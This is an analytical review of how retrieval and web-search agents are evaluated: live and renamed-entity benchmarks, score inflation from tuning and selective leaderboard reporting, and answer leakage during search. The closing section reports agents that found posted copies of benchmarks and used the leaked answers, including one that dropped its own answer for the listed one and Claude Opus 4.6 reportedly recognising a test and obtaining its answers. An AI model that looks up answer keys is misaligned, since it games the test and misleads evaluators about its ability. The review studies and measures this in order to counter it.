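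The drops also seem too large to be explained by lost remembered answers alone. Under the simple formula, a system that loses all its remembered answers should drop by c(1 − q), which is about 8 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 22 for MiniMax on the pass@4 figures above. Their actual drops were 23 and 32 points, though these are averages over four attempts, so the comparison is rough. Part of the difference could come from background knowledge that helps an agent choose what to search for, which would fit the findings on query origins. Part could come from the difficulty of reaching the pages.

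The models with the highest closed-book scores did not lose the most points on the new questions. MiniMax answered almost twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly as GLM 5.1 in the closed-book test, but its score dropped slightly less on the new questions (32.4 points against 34.1).

### How much did the ranking change?

Fan and colleagues conclude that rankings on static benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on new questions. They base this on the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.87 between two static benchmarks, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, but 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp.

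With only 11 models, that difference means little. A 95% confidence interval around 0.74 runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.93, which includes 0.87. The scores printed in the paper give 0.77 for the second comparison, and most of the remaining difference comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranks last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the correlation with LiveBrowseComp is 0.92, higher than the 0.86 between the two static benchmarks.

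DeepSeek v3.2 may be a good searcher that scores too low on static tests because it has less stored knowledge. But one such model cannot show that static rankings are generally no longer reliable. Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the top three on both benchmarks, and only the first two change order. Their LiveBrowseComp scores are within two points of one another, and the standard error of a score near 40% on 335 questions can be as high as 2.7 points.

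The models' scores also moved closer together, from a range of 26 points on BrowseComp to 15 on LiveBrowseComp. Differences in what the models already know can spread their scores out, and new questions remove the advantage of knowing more. The masking formula predicts the opposite effect, but only for retrievers that serve the same model.

The software around a model can change its score by more than the gaps between models in the ranking. Pang and colleagues measured DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 48.1% on LiveBrowseComp, almost ten points above its score in the original paper. They ran four systems on both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp with their own setup, and the ranking was the same on both. Four systems of very different strength are a weak test, but the result doesn't support the claim that the two benchmarks rank systems differently.

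LiveBrowseComp will also become less useful over time, because models trained after the spring of 2026 can learn its facts. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) tries to avoid this with 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Software writes the questions from fresh web pages and can replace them as models learn the answers. Like LiveSearchBench, EvoBrowseComp depends on a supply of new events.

### New names in old questions

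SeedRG, a method from Liu and colleagues, makes unfamiliar questions without new events. It takes a question and its supporting text from an existing benchmark and replaces the people, places and things with invented ones. One original question is about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, who is Italian-Scottish. In the new version, the band is called Mellow Vibes Harmony and the answer is Galician-Welsh.

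The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o-mini in these experiments) extracts a reasoning graph from the question and its text. The nodes are named things and the edges are the relations between them, such as "lead singer of".
2. The model proposes an invented replacement of the same type for each node, so that a composer becomes another composer and a city another city. The software makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and the text.
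3. The software extracts the graph again and rejects the item if its structure has changed. This is meant to keep the question as hard as before.
4. A model answers the new question three times without the text. If any response contains the correct answer, the software discards the item and tries other names.

The researchers applied this to HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (WikiHop below), whose questions need several articles to answer, and to QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table compares closed-book and gold-context accuracy on the original and new questions.

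| Question set and model | Closed-book, original | Closed-book, SeedRG | Gold-context, original | Gold-context, SeedRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 13.5% | 93.2% | 73.0% |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 4.1% | 81.1% | 51.4% |
| WikiHop, GPT-5 | 62.9% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 57.1% |
| WikiHop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 92.9% | 78.6% |
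| WikiHop, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 5.7% | 81.4% | 57.1% |
| QASC, GPT-5 | 75.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| QASC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 17.0% | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| QASC, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0% | 16.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% |

Closed-book accuracy fell sharply in every case. The smallest relative reduction was 67%, for Claude on WikiHop, although the abstract incorrectly gives it as 78%. The graph and the rejection step seem to help, since closed-book accuracy was still 18% to 53% when the researchers only asked a model to write new questions about different things.

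The fall in gold-context accuracy is more troubling, because the models had the right text. Some fall is natural, since memory had supported the original scores. The simple formula estimates that, given the text, GPT-5 could answer about 68% of the HotpotQA questions it didn't already know. It knew almost none of the altered questions in advance, so it should have scored about 68% on them, but it scored 43.2%. Either the replacements made the questions harder or clumsier, or familiar names help a model to read. Keeping the shape of the graph evidently doesn't guarantee equal difficulty.

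The room for retrieval to improve accuracy did not always grow. For Gemini on HotpotQA, the gap between closed-book and gold-context accuracy shrank from 50.0 points to 47.3.

### Do the new questions separate retrievers better?

Liu and colleagues compared four retrieval methods on the old and new questions. SemanticRAG uses ordinary vector search. HippoRAG and GraphRAG build a graph of the facts in the documents, and OG-RAG organises the documents with a predefined scheme of concepts. The next table gives the gap in points between the best and worst methods.

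| Question set and model | Original questions | SeedRG questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 2.7 | 17.6 |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| WikiHop, GPT-5 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| WikiHop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| WikiHop, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2 | 14.3 |

The paper emphasises the GPT-5 result on HotpotQA, which matches the masking formula's prediction. The spread between methods also grew on QASC, from 3 points to 7 with GPT-5 and from 1 to 5 with Claude. On WikiHop, though, the original questions separated the methods better than the new ones did with all three models. With GPT-5, HippoRAG beat GraphRAG by 18.6 points on the original WikiHop questions. The formula predicts that this lead should grow to about 44 points on the new questions, but it shrank to 8.6.

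HippoRAG also mostly stayed in first place. The researchers' results show it ahead of OG-RAG and GraphRAG on the original HotpotQA and WikiHop with every model, though by only one question on HotpotQA with GPT-5. They nevertheless write that this lead cannot be seen on the original benchmarks. On the new versions, HippoRAG leads in five of six cases and ties with GraphRAG in the other.

These sets are small, with 74 questions from HotpotQA, 70 from WikiHop and 100 from QASC. One HotpotQA question is worth 1.4 points. On the new HotpotQA questions, GPT-5 scored higher with HippoRAG (47.3%) than with the correct documents (43.2%), but the difference is only three questions and is probably due to chance. Generating the WikiHop set four times produced the same best and worst methods each time. This suggests the generation method is stable, but it doesn't make up for the small number of original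 questions.

### Do invented facts represent real use?

Invented names remove help that a system would have in real use. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SynthWorlds* with two versions of one corpus. They took a connected set of facts from Wikidata and had a language model write more than 6,000 documents about them, once with the real names and once with invented ones. The two versions had identical sentence structures and links, and the 1,200 questions differed only in the names.

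Without documents, the models' F1 scores (word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100) were about 20 on the real version and about 0 on the invented one. Under the simple formula, retrieval should narrow this gap because it can supply facts the models haven't memorized. Instead, one round of retrieval widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between reasoning and searching, the gap narrowed by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively.

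The main cause was the retriever, which found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. The retriever was a version of HippoRAG that used a language model to index the documents, so retrieval could also depend on what that model had memorized. When Gu and colleagues gave the models the correct documents along with some distractors, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones.

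This makes the large fall in gold-context accuracy under SeedRG look more like damage to the questions than an effect of unfamiliar names. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with more careful replacements. It rewrote 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented names, dates and numbers, under rules that kept the text consistent. For example, the dead and the injured still had to add up to the stated number of casualties. When given the text, nine models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points overall, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 falling from 95.7% to 92.3%. Scores on some types of question fell further, by up to 15.7 points.

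Whether invented names make for a fair test depends on what the system is for. A company's internal documents are full of products, projects and people absent from a public model's training data, so a corpus of invented names may be more realistic than Wikipedia for testing a system that searches them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) goes further and generates whole corpora from a database of made-up facts, so that every answer is known in advance and a new random seed gives a new corpus. But a system that searches the public web mostly gets questions about real things. Its background knowledge legitimately helps it choose search terms and recognise relevant pages, and a test with invented names doesn't measure that ability.

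Replacing names can also make a text contradict what a model has memorized. Earlier experiments disagree about how often models then answer from memory. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models in one study gave their memorized answer in 47% of cases after researchers swapped a name in the text. In another, models followed the text 96% of the time when it was a fluent passage written to support the false answer. The quality of the text seems to explain much of the difference, which is a reason to worry about replacing names automatically.

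SeedRG avoids the most direct form of conflict because it renames the things in the question too. A model has no memory of Mellow Vibes Harmony that could contradict the text. Problems arise if an invented name happens to be real. When Liu and colleagues had a model write questions freely, it made up a band called The Echoes with a guitarist named Alex Chen. Without the text, the tested model answered Vic Briggs, the guitarist of a real band called The Echoes. Liu and colleagues found such clashes in 53% to 70% of the freely written questions and in none of the SeedRG ones.

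Incomplete replacement is another risk. Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of names and numbers they replaced in a text. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the text became wholly invented. Models apparently have trouble with statements about things they still recognise when a text is only half changed. However, they rarely just repeated the true fact, as only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the answer from the original text.

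Consistent replacement takes work. Tighidet and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the replacement rules, questions and answers, and 15 people then checked them. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed correction, and the checking took about 200 hours for 100 documents.

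## Does repeated tuning on one test set inflate scores?

When a developer tries many retrievers, prompts or rerankers (models that reorder the retrieved passages) on one test set and keeps the variant with the highest score, this favours lucky variants as well as good ones. This is overfitting by selection, and unlike training contamination, it can happen without any leaked data.

### The best of fifty equal variants

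Five passage lengths, five prompts and two retrievers make 50 variants. Suppose that every one of them would get exactly 50% right on an endless supply of questions, and that the developer tests them on 300. The standard error of one score is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 2.9 points

About two thirds of the variants will score between 47% and 53%. But the highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or 6.5 points here. So the developer will typically report about 56.5% for a system that will score 50% on new questions.

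Variants of one system tend to fail on the same questions, so their errors are rarely independent. If two variants agree (both right or both wrong) on a share a of the questions, and would agree on a share a₀ if their errors were independent, the inflation is multiplied by about √((1 − a)/(1 − a₀)). At 50% accuracy a₀ is 50%, so 85% agreement reduces the 6.5 points to 3.6.

| Questions | Standard error | Best of 10, independent | Best of 50, independent | Best of 50, 85% agreement |
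|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Real variants also differ in quality, so tuning on a test set can improve a system while overstating the improvement. If the true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, the same as the noise, the best of 50 independent variants will score about 9.2 points above the average. Half of that lead comes from higher true accuracy and the rest from luck.

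The example assumes that the developer fixed all 50 variants in advance. In practice, people look at the results before deciding what to try next, which can make the error larger. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), the possible error from k fixed variants on n test items grows like √(log k / n), but a simple strategy that combines variants according to their past scores can raise it to the order of √(k/n). Going from 50 variants to 100 increases the first expression by about 8% and the second by 41%.

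### Less overfitting than people feared

Image recognition researchers worried for years that tuning on the same few test sets had inflated their scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

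Tuning probably did not cause the drop. Such a drop can combine overfitting to the old test items, a difference in difficulty between the old and new items, and chance. The test sets were too large for chance to explain it. The newest models generally lost less than older ones, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, since their developers had seen the most results on the old images. On ImageNet, each point of improvement on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so a small difference in how people had selected the images was enough to lower the accuracy of a decade of models by more than ten points.

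In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. The split is usually random, so the two parts should be similarly difficult. If competitors overfit to the public part, public scores should rise above private ones. They mostly didn't, even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. Among the top submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

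Mania and colleagues give one reason, the agreement between models that the worked example allowed for. On average, two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The size of the test set also matters. Under the standard bound, which ignores this agreement, 50,000 images are enough to test about 257,000 fixed models with a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true value.

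No RAG benchmark discussed so far comes close to that protection. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples, and several of their outliers had tiny test sets, including one with 90 public examples. LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions, and the SeedRG sets have 70 to 100. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) lists 49 and 50 test queries for two of BEIR's datasets. BEIR's headline score averages many datasets, which reduces noise, but that doesn't help a developer who tunes on only one.

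A test set can also contain less independent data than its number of questions suggests. Another Kaggle outlier had about 4,000 examples, recorded from only seven people. Three hundred questions written from 20 documents could have the same problem, because a passage length that happens to suit one document will help on all 15 of its questions.

### Retrievers trained close to the test

The evidence from retrieval is less reassuring, though it does not isolate the effect of selecting models by their test scores. BEIR now forms the retrieval part of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), whose leaderboard ranks embedding models (the models that turn texts into vectors for a retriever). BEIR was designed to test retrievers on tasks they had not trained for, but developers have since trained on data from the same sources, which is a stronger form of tuning than selection.

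In *AIR-BENCH*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) created a separate retrieval benchmark by having a language model write questions from real documents. They compared two versions of one embedding model, bge-en-icl, that differ in how much of their training data comes from the domains in MTEB and BEIR. The first two rows below use nDCG@10, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results, and the last row uses recall at 10.

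| Benchmark | Less training data from MTEB/BEIR domains | More such data |
|---|---|---|
| BEIR | 59.59 | 61.67 |
| AIR-Bench, question answering | 54.46 | 53.60 |
| AIR-Bench, long documents | 73.43 | 72.62 |

With the extra data, the model rose from sixth to second of 15 on BEIR but fell from first to second on AIR-Bench's question-answering task. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the losses are under a point.

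The wider comparison is harder to interpret. Based on the published scores, the rank correlation between BEIR and AIR-Bench question answering is 0.80 for all 15 retrievers but only 0.33 for the nine largest, which compete for the top places. Some of that disagreement would arise without any overfitting. Chen and colleagues had a language model write new questions for MS MARCO, an older collection based on Bing searches, and the rankings on the generated and original human-labelled versions correlated at 0.82. Changing who wrote the questions therefore changed the rankings about as much as moving from BEIR to AIR-Bench did across all 15 retrievers.

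### Public and private scores

Leaderboard maintainers can check for overfitting by keeping some datasets private. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced a retrieval leaderboard with both open and private datasets, where only the maintainers run models on the private ones. A large drop in scores from the open to the private datasets would suggest overfitting, and Hugging Face reported that some models already showed such a drop.

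The drop is a poor measure by itself, because the private sets are different datasets and not a random half of the open ones, as on Kaggle. stephantul, in *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, published scores for four small embedding models, and all four did much better on the private sets:

| Model | Public | Private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| potion-multilingual-128m | 23.23 | 36.63 | +13.4 |
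| static-similarity-mrl-multilingual-v1 | 24.54 | 43.73 | +19.2 |
| potion-base-8m | 24.11 | 37.45 | +13.3 |
| static-retrieval-mrl-en-v1 | 29.09 | 44.48 | +15.4 |

These models scored higher on the private sets because those sets were easier for them, and even a model that had overfitted the public sets by five points would still have scored higher on the private ones. It makes more sense to compare models with each other. The two multilingual models scored almost the same on MTEB (47.23 and 47.24) and were 1.3 points apart on RTEB's public sets, but they were 7.1 points apart on its private sets. The public scores may overstate how good the first model is, or the second may be better at the kinds of text in the private sets.

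The private sets aren't entirely unseen either. One comes from TAT-QA, a public set of financial questions, and others draw on the public sets FiQA and CoNaLa. A model trained on those would also do well on the private sets, so the gap between its public and private scores wouldn't reveal that training.

Readers cannot currently make the comparison on the leaderboard itself. According to a note on MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page, the maintainers have temporarily removed the private column, and an MTEB code change excludes the private datasets from the ranking.

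A model may do well on public tests and badly at work for more than one reason. InfoQ (2025), reporting on RTEB's launch, blamed such failures on indirect training on the test data. Wei, Han and Yang (2025), in *Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval*, point instead to the specialised terms in company documents. A retriever that has never seen a firm's product names will struggle with them even if exposure to test data didn't inflate its BEIR score.

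### Publishing only the best result

Selection does more damage when outsiders can't see it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where users write a prompt, compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Its questions are always new, which makes it a useful case here even though it isn't a RAG benchmark.

Chatbot Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

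The gap between the identical copies is well within chance, which shows how keeping only the best score can inflate it. Each rating had a margin of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. The paper's simulations are less helpful because it gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's good faith.

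They also found that a model can overfit to the kinds of prompts Chatbot Arena users write, and that a steady supply of new prompts does not prevent this. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

### How much of this applies to full RAG pipelines?

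These studies tested image classifiers, competition entries, embedding models and chatbots. None tuned passage length, retriever, reranker and prompt together on one set of questions and then measured the chosen pipeline on fresh ones. The size of the effect for a full RAG system therefore still has to be inferred.

Repeated tuning may inflate scores only modestly. Variants that share a generator will answer many of the same questions from memory, and if they also share a corpus, they will fail on the same questions where the corpus lacks the answer. But the test sets are small and a pipeline has many settings. Inflation of a few points on 300 questions seems plausible, which is enough to reverse a close ranking but not to make a bad system look good.

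A developer could measure the inflation with little effort by splitting the questions at random into two halves, choosing the best of the 50 variants on one half, scoring it on the other, and repeating this with many different splits. The average drop in score from the first half to the second estimates the inflation for a test set half the size. Questions from the same document should stay in the same half.

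### New questions and hidden answers

Testing on new questions removes the part of a system's score that came from luck on the old ones, provided that the developer chose the system before seeing the new ones. This protection ends once people start tuning on the new release. A release of 300 questions is also too small to reliably reveal an inflation of three or four points, because the new score has its own standard error of 2.9 points. And a lower score may just mean that the new questions are harder, as with ImageNet.

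Hiding the answers prevents developers from training on them, but developers can still submit many versions and keep the one that scores best. The developer in the worked example did this without seeing any answers, using only fifty scores, which any server that scores every submission would provide. Kaggle's private scores prevent this kind of selection because competitors don't see them until they can no longer change anything. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend that every submitted score stay public and that each company test only a few private variants at a time, for instance three. If a company could submit only three variants in total, the expected inflation in the worked example would be 2.4 points instead of 6.5.

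Neither measure helps when every release has the same quirks. If a program writes each question from a single news article, a developer may find that short passages and a retriever that returns only three of them score best. Those settings will keep scoring best on each new release, hidden or not, but will give worse answers to users whose questions need five documents. Hugging Face warns of a similar bias in its own leaderboard, where about half the datasets started as question-answering sets. Their questions may share many words with the source text, which favours retrievers that match keywords. OKBench's questions also come directly from the articles, so the same bias could explain some of BM25's large lead there, and it would recur in each day's release.

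The same goes for a prompt that happens to score well with the LLM judge, or a retriever tuned to the language of news when the product will search contracts. To catch these problems, a developer needs some questions from a different source, preferably real ones from the people who will use the system.

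## Can a searching system find the test's answers online?

A system that searches the live web can find a test's answers if somebody has posted them online. In one case, a research agent from the AI search company Perplexity worked out a wrong answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. It then found a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets, and gave the answer listed there instead.

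*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gives the first formal account of the problem. Its definition includes pages that give only clues to an answer, if the clues derive from the test itself. Contamination can occur even if the model's training data is clean, because the leaked page enters the prompt during the test. Better retrieval can make the problem worse, since a page that repeats the question word for word closely matches the query.

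### What a leak adds to a score

Suppose that a share ℓ of the questions leaks. The system answers a share a₁ of these correctly with the leak and would answer a share a₀ correctly without it. The leak then raises the overall score by

ℓ(a₁ − a₀)

Search logs reveal ℓ and a₁. To measure a₀, researchers have to run the same questions again with the leak blocked.

In mid-2025, Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity agents on HLE, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved any Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name. About 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions met this criterion. The check is crude because it misses copies on other sites and can match unrelated addresses, since "hle" also occurs in words like "athlete".

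Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the contaminated questions by about 15 points. Those questions made up 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the drop is about half a point on the whole benchmark, which matters only when comparing systems with close scores. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools couldn't read its dataset pages.

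### Three levels of leakage in medical questions

Exam questions also circulate on revision sites, flashcards and forums. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore searched more widely for leaks from six sets of medical and biological questions. They distinguish three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that suggests a benchmark or a site with exam questions. A list of address patterns detects this.
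- **Question-context leakage:** a retrieved page contains the question's wording or source passage but not its answer. The detector measures the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question, relative to the question's length.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** a page contains both the question and its correct answer. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decides whether this is so.

Wang and colleagues checked only the explicit-answer detector against human judgement. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, reviewers agreed with about 95% of its detections but did not look for leaks it had missed. On part of Medbullets, another set of licensing-style questions, it raised no false alarms and found 83% of the leaks. The 83% must be based on at most a dozen leaks, because the detector flagged only ten search steps in the whole set. The metadata detector looks too broad, because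 its patterns include the words "test" and "question" and could match an ordinary page about a blood test.

The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose search logs are fully visible. Alibaba made the agent and employs some of the researchers. The table is calculated from their published counts and percentages. The last column uses the formula above, with accuracy on the other questions as an estimate of a₀.

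| Benchmark | Questions | Explicitly leaked | Accuracy on leaked | Accuracy on the rest | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.1% | 0.2 points |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.4% | 0.2 points |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 84.7% | 2.5 points |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.3% | 0.3 points |
| HLE subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 23.3% | 1.5 points |
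| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 75.8% | 0.4 points |

The agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. After an explicit leak, accuracy exceeded 95% on three benchmarks and came very close to that on MedMCQA, but it was only 74% on MedXpertQA. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that it exceeded 95% regardless of task difficulty.

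The headline figure for inflation, up to 4%, comes from the HLE subset and is weaker. It appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no suspicious address in the search results (20.8%). Only three questions had an explicit leak, and these added at most two points to the overall score. Most of the other 69 questions outside the clean group had nothing worse than a suspicious address. The agent got 16 of the 77 clean questions right and 21 of the other 72. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

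MedMCQA gives firmer evidence of inflation because it has hundreds of leaked questions. The table's estimate of 2.5 points assumes that, without the leaks, the agent would have done as well on these questions as on the rest. If searching would not have helped at all on these questions, a₀ might be closer to 72.5%, the agent's accuracy with search switched off. The inflation would then be about 5.4 points.

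Leak rates also depend on the agent. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, and Step Deep Research did so for nine. Gemini scored 99% on these questions with search and 97% without it, so leaks could have inflated its score only slightly.

### Are leaked questions as hard as the others?

Wang and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their assumption that the groups of questions they compare are equally difficult. The agent did worse on questions with a suspicious address in the search results than on those without one, by 4.8 points on MedQA and 4.1 points on MedMCQA. One likely reason is that hard questions lead to longer searches, which give the agent more chances to find a copy of the test.

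They also followed the agent's provisional answer from step to step. On MedMCQA, the accuracy of that answer rose from 19% at the step where an explicit leak occurred to 79% one step later. This is strong evidence that the agent used the leaked answers, but it doesn't show how much the leaks inflated the final score. The agent might have reached many of the same answers later without the leak, and a step without any provisional answer counted as wrong.

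Running the same questions again with the source of the leak blocked avoids assuming that contaminated and clean questions are equally hard. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the contaminated GPQA questions fell. Comparing the two groups of questions had hidden this effect, because the agents did no better on the contaminated questions than on the clean ones.

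Pang and colleagues did the same with BrowseComp. They blocked known hosts of benchmark data and filtered out search queries and results that named the test. They counted a leak only if both a text pattern and an LLM judge flagged it.

| Agent | Leak rate | Leaked questions, unblocked | Leaked questions, blocked | All questions, unblocked | All questions, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
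| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

With the leaks blocked, three agents did worse on the leaked questions than on the benchmark as a whole and two did better, so no standard correction for difficulty would work. For Agents-A1, using the clean questions to estimate a₀ would put the inflation at about 3.6 points, but its score fell by 5.1 points when the leaks were blocked. Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate evidence, since the blocks covered GitHub repositories, which can also contain it.

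The five agents stayed in the same order, but Agents-A1 fell behind Pang and colleagues' own model, which scored 61.6%. Although Pang and colleagues had an interest in that result, repeating the same questions is still a better test than comparing results on different ones.

### Corrections to published scores

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered its published BrowseComp scores for two models after improving its detection of leaked answers. According to the changelog in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the score for a team of agents running that model fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The new check flagged 11 questions. When Anthropic reran these with the leaks removed, the agents still answered eight correctly. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a fall from 82.62% to 82.07%, and five of 11 flagged answers were still correct on the second run.

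For single agents, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers wrong. Three were from Opus, whose score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and nine were from Sonnet, whose score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. This method probably lowers the scores too much, because the team results suggest that the agents could have answered some of these questions without finding the test's answers online.

The corrections are tiny, but they cover only leaks that an earlier check had missed, so they don't show what an unchecked run would have scored. The Decoder reported that in at least one case, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and obtained its answers.

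### How exposed are common question sets?

In the University of Washington dissertation *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, Dammu (2026) audited five question sets for both training contamination and leaks during search. Most developers do not publish their training data, so Dammu used C4, a large public collection of web text, as a stand-in. For the search audit, Dammu entered each question into a tool that combines several search engines and checked the first three pages of results. A question counted as exposed if any of several tests for overlapping text found a match.

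| Question set | C4: question | C4: question and answer | Search: question | Search: question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 3.9% | 2.6% | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| HotpotQA | 9.4% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| WebQuestions | 7.7% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| SimpleQA | 11.5% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| FreshQA | 9.6% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

A test set's exposure in C4 doesn't predict its exposure in search. SQuAD, whose questions come from Wikipedia passages, has the lowest rate in C4 and the highest in search. Pages with both question and answer also ranked high, at average positions from 2.8 to 9.7 across the sets, so a RAG system could easily pass them to its generator.

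Dammu calls these rates lower bounds because overlap tests miss paraphrases. But the rates also count pages unrelated to the benchmarks. For a FreshQA question about the shortest war in history, the page counted as contamination is the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article on the Anglo-Zanzibar War. C4 comes from a web crawl of April 2019, years before SimpleQA and FreshQA appeared, so its matches for those two sets cannot be copies of the benchmarks. The search results give better evidence of leaks, since they included hundreds of pages from Hugging Face and SQuAD's own website, but some of their matches are Wikipedia articles that a good retriever should find. The audit did not measure how exposure affects scores.

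### Comparing the remedies

Blocklists take little effort and let testing on the live web continue, but they block only known copies. The official HLE and GPQA datasets on Hugging Face have restricted access, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some had removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers exclude test data from training. Dammu also found test questions in research papers and on discussion sites. Blocking every such site would also remove much of the useful web.

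Limiting a search to pages from before the benchmark's release is an unreliable alternative, because search engines apply such limits badly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes and searched for pages from before each question opened. At least one page still revealed the outcome for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some sites had updated old pages or added links to newer stories beside them, and others displayed wrong dates. These leaks involved information about later events rather than copies of a test, but a page updated with benchmark answers could pass the filter in the same way.

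Inspecting search logs can catch leaks on sites that nobody thought to block. For HLE, Anthropic blocks known sources and also has a model read every transcript. People then check the suspicious ones and mark the answer wrong if they confirm a leak. Inspection requires complete logs, but many commercial agents return only a summary and a list of sources. Publishing the logs lets outsiders check the result, but it can also put the questions and answers back on the web. Han and colleagues warn of this risk but published their own logs so that others could audit them.

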